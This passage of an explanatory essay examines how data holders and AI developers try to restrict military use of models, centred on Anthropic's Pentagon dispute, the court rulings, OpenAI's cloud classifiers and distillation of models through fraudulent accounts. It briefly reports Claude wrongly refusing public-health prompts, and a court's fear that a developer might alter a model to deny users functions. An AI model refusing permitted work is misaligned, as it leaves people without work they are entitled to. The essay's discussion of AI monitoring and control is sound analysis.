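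Microsoft acted because journalists had found the recordings. According to the Guardian, the unit moved them elsewhere within days of the first article. Companies that host confidential work usually promise not to read it, which makes them slow to notice misuse. The people whose calls the unit recorded had no contract with Microsoft and influenced the outcome only through the press.

The developer sees even less on a closed network. US defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin describes the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic had handed a model to the defence department or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave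 each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and because this control is built into the weights, it works even on a network that no outsider can see. Models can also wrongly refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The archive's vision model has no equivalent control, since a traffic engineer and a gunner could submit the same picture.

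### Meta and OpenAI change their rules

When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023, its acceptable use policy explicitly banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", along with espionage.

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer military questions and help with intelligence work. The resulting tool, ChatBIT, may have had little practical value, since the researchers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue and did not report whether anyone had put it into service. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no account it could close to stop the use. The use came to light only because the researchers had published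 a paper about it.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. This was an exception to its policy. Meta already had more than a dozen partners for this, so the announcement can't have been only a reaction to ChatBIT.

Meta could make the exception because the ban was in its own acceptable use policy. Users promise the developer that they will follow such a policy, and the developer can release them from that promise at any time. A data holder that had let Meta train on its data because of the policy would have had no legal complaint unless Meta had separately promised to keep the ban.

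OpenAI changed its rules more quietly. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. Two days later, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed the phrase. The new policy still prohibited customers from developing or using weapons, but it no longer barred all military use. In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

Two large news organisations, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, had agreed to license material to OpenAI in the six months before the change. The full terms of those agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either organisation could have objected. A publisher that had relied on the old policy to rule out military use would have needed a clause in its own contract to keep that restriction.

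### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an unusually well-documented public case of a supplier trying to keep a use restriction in a military contract. The company's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself. In July 2025, with both prohibitions in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

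That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused.

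On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes intended to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

One of the department's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection to that use. The archive would have to ask contractors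 much the same question to find out whether anyone was breaking its ban.

### Two courts, two statutes

Lin set aside one of the designations on 27 August 2026. It was made under section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not meet that definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI. She added that the department was still free to choose another supplier.

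On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier's good intentions made no difference. He accepted the department's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic had said it had no remote switch, but the court answered that the department would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic trained its own values into each one.

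Katsas also saw no retaliation, because in his view the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought Congress had not meant the Act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

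On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

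The majority's reading, if it stands, would also count against technical controls. The judges worried that a supplier could deny the military a function it relied on. A model that needed a key from the archive each time it was deployed would be a much clearer example of that risk than Claude was, because the key is meant to let the archive deny the function.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that permits "all lawful purposes", with conditions about law and oversight. To enforce its own limits, OpenAI relies on where the models run. They stay in the cloud, where OpenAI operates the safety software around them and uses classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of request, to check for forbidden uses. OpenAI does not install models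 on "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer, because someone might use them there for autonomous weapons.

That last term is close to what the archive needs. A ban on installing the vision model outside the developer's servers would keep it out of most drones, and the developer would know if it had broken the ban. The rest of the arrangement is harder to assess. If a classifier flagged a lawful operation that OpenAI disliked, the company would have to explain why a contract allowing use for all lawful purposes did not cover it. Amodei reportedly called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, but outsiders can't judge whether he is right because they can't see the logs of classified work.

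Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that other companies have since signed agreements that appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

### The argument against private vetoes

Whatever a court finally decides about the designation, the Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers limit military operations. Unlike a software company's managers, a government answers to voters, who can remove it if it fights badly or unjustly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the military's rules could not be left "in the hands of one private company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the practical argument that an army can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A commander under missile attack would not want to wait for a company's answer,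 but Michael recalled in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions.

The argument is stronger for data holders. Anthropic was one supplier with two prohibitions, but a large model may contain data from thousands of sources. If each could forbid a purpose, an army would struggle to find any operation that none of them objected to. Some suppliers would also object for reasons other than pacifism. A Lawfare article pointed out that a future president might want to drop a company that refused to support asylum processing or the enforcement of civil rights. A government bound by every supplier's conditions would have to accept those refusals as well.

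But the objection applies mainly to controls that operate after an army has come to depend on a system. It is much weaker against someone who declines to supply the system, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The archive is asking to do roughly the same. It doesn't claim a say in what the army does, and the army can hire people to outline vehicles in its own photographs.

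Google declined in this way in 2018, when it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the contract, and Toh and Mullins report that the software that came out of Maven has since supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The employees kept Google out of later work on the programme but did not stop the programme, and an archive can hope for about the same result.

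OkCupid had given its users' photos to Clarifai, a computer vision company that also worked on Maven. This does not mean the photos were used for Maven, but the users had no way to find out whether they were.

### What a data holder can learn from the dispute

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the military as a customer. An archive that wants no military use at all might regard that loss as a success, but an incomplete one, because Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract but could not take back the models it had already delivered. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes reports that the military went on using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. Months later, according to Toh and Mullins, the military was still struggling to remove Claude from important systems.

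A data holder is in a weaker position than Anthropic was. Anthropic could negotiate with the department directly, knew roughly where its model was, could afford to sue in two courts, and was hard to replace. The archive would have to persuade its customer to negotiate and sue on its behalf, at the customer's expense. Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few developers would risk that for the supplier of 1% of their training images. Most would agree to the Pentagon's terms and train the next model without the archive.

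This is one dispute in one country, between a company and an administration that were openly hostile to each other. A defence ministry elsewhere might accept a supplier's condition without objection, and such agreements rarely become public. Still, the archive would be unwise to assume that a developer will defend its condition against an important customer.

### Money instead of an injunction

Suppose a court ruled that the vision model contained copies of the archive's photographs, giving the archive the copyright claim it lacks. The archive could then ask for an injunction, a court order to stop using the model, if the user were an ordinary company, but not if it were the US government.

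The reason is section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code. When the government infringes a copyright, the owner's only remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". In effect, the government can use a copyrighted work without permission as long as it pays afterwards, much as it can take land for a road.

The US Navy copied a program for viewing three-dimensional graphics, made by the German company Bitmanagement, onto hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2021 the Federal Circuit appeals court held that the Navy had infringed the copyright, because its licence was conditional on using a second program to track how many people were running the first, and it had failed to do so. Bitmanagement was awarded $154,400, a small fraction of what it had asked for, and the appeals court upheld that sum in 2025.

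Section 1498 also protects contractors and subcontractors, but only when they act for the government and with its "authorization or consent". The standard consent clause in federal contracts covers patented inventions, so in a copyright case a court may have to infer consent from the contract and what officials did. If the contractor copied the vision model to fulfil an army order, the archive would probably have to sue the government instead. If the contractor built its drone software on its own initiative, or was selling it to private customers, the archive could sue the contractor and ask for an injunction. It could do the same to the developer over the model's original training, because the developer did that work for civilian customers and not for the government.

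The compensation is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts the works. The statute includes the minimum damages in copyright law, normally $750 per work. The minimum would be $37.5 million if a court treated the archive's 50,000 photographs as separate works, but only $750 if it treated them as one compilation. An archive that objects to targeting might not want the money in either case.

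The section does not apply to claims that arise in a foreign country, and other countries have their own rules about government use. It also does not excuse the developer from its contract with the archive.

### Record companies and song generators

Data holders have sometimes changed how a deployed product works. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two online services that generate songs from written descriptions. The companies alleged that both services had trained on the companies' recordings without permission.

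Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025. They agreed to launch a service in 2026 trained on licensed music, and Udio immediately stopped its users from downloading the songs they had made. After customers complained, Udio gave them 48 hours to download their existing songs. Warner settled with Udio on 19 November and with Suno six days later. Under the Suno agreement, Suno was to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026 and limit downloads to paying users, with a monthly cap. Artists could choose whether Suno's users could make songs with their names and voices. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when Warner settled.

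These terms affect which model runs, what customers may do with its output and whose voice it can imitate. Few data licences have had as much effect on deployment.

The record companies had several advantages that the archive lacks. Three of them control most of the world's commercially important recordings, so a music service could settle with nearly all the important rights holders in three negotiations. They could also seek the same high damages per work as the authors who sued Anthropic. They had little trouble proving what the model was trained on, because Suno admitted in court that its data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Suno and Udio also ran their models on their own servers, so Udio could switch off downloads for everyone in a day, which would have been impossible if it had published its weights.

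The record companies also wanted payment, which a licensed service can provide and still make money. A developer that agrees to refuse military customers loses their business, and the archive can't offer it a share of any revenue in return. The archive's best chance of comparable bargaining power is to negotiate jointly with the few other archives that have similar photographs, and to deal only with developers that host their models.

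### Models trained on a model's answers

Hosting a model doesn't stop customers from distilling it, and distillation can be cheap. If the developer's service charged a tenth of a cent per picture, the contractor could have a million of its own aerial pictures outlined for $1,000 and train a new detector on the results.

AI companies have had great trouble stopping customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, which OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy legitimate customer could easily exceed that, so a limit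 on each account would not have helped much.

The companies' legal position is not much better. Copyright may not protect a model's answers, which would leave the companies with a contract claim against whoever opened the account, who may have used a false name and may be in another country. If Anthropic, with full logs and its own security staff, can't reliably keep its answers out of rival models, the archive can't expect the developer of a small vision service to manage it.

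Restrictions can disappear over several generations of datasets and models without anyone hiding anything. Researchers at Stanford made the Alpaca data by collecting answers from an OpenAI model whose terms forbade building competitors, and they restricted the data to non-commercial use. Agaram's developers trained their Tamil model partly on Alpaca and allowed commercial use of it. Someone who downloads Agaram has not agreed to OpenAI's or Stanford's terms.

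A contract that covers distilled models, as Open RAIL-M does, would help against a known customer but not against a buyer who got the distilled model from someone else.

### Export controls and procurement rules

Public rules apply even to people who have signed no contract, so they might succeed where a chain of contracts fails. Two kinds of public rules already govern the movement of military technology.

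Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, explains how they might apply to AI. A model can count as software if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item such as a weapon. Training data can conceivably count as technical information. Even a model that is not on a control list needs a licence if the exporter is sending it for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

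The contractor's version of the vision model, fine-tuned on armoured vehicles and built into a drone, would probably meet the first test. The archive's photographs probably would not, since outlines of buildings and cars have many peaceful uses. SIPRI suggests that labels can indicate what data is for, because people prepare a dataset to suit what they want the model to do. An archive that outlined only tanks would be easier to classify.

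Governments have already regulated software close to the archive's field. In January 2020 the United States began requiring a licence to export certain programs to any country except Canada. These programs were for training neural networks to find objects such as vehicles and houses in aerial and satellite images. The rule covered the training software, so it would not necessarily have applied to a finished model.

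Export rules generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so they usually don't cover published weights, and the volunteers could post their smaller copy without a licence. Enforcement is also difficult when the exporter sends a file instead of physical goods. SIPRI notes that authorities rarely see such transfers and may need digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers don't realise that the rules apply to them.

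Export controls also have a different aim from the archive's. A government uses them to keep technology away from rivals and embargoed states, and they don't restrict its own army. They might have helped against ChatBIT if Meta had not published the weights, but they would not stop drones from being built domestically.

Procurement rules come closer to stopping a prohibited use, because they govern what an army buys. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should use purchasing to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements before anyone deploys a system. A government could, for example, require bidders to document their training data and the conditions attached to it, and refuse models that broke those conditions. The army's own rules would then require it to follow the data holder's terms, even without a contract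 between them.

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the US government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, but that other purchasing routes divide rights differently between the government and the supplier. A supplier's restrictions may therefore apply under one contract but not another. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate because each agreement settles public policy questions for only one supplier.

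The Pentagon has complained about private companies making military policy. Congress could answer that complaint by passing a law against autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance that applied whatever model the military used. Such a law would not help the archive much, because the archive also objects to military uses that legislatures tend to approve of. Government purchasing rules can also work against restrictions. In January 2026, for example, Hegseth ordered officials to obtain AI on terms that allowed any lawful use.
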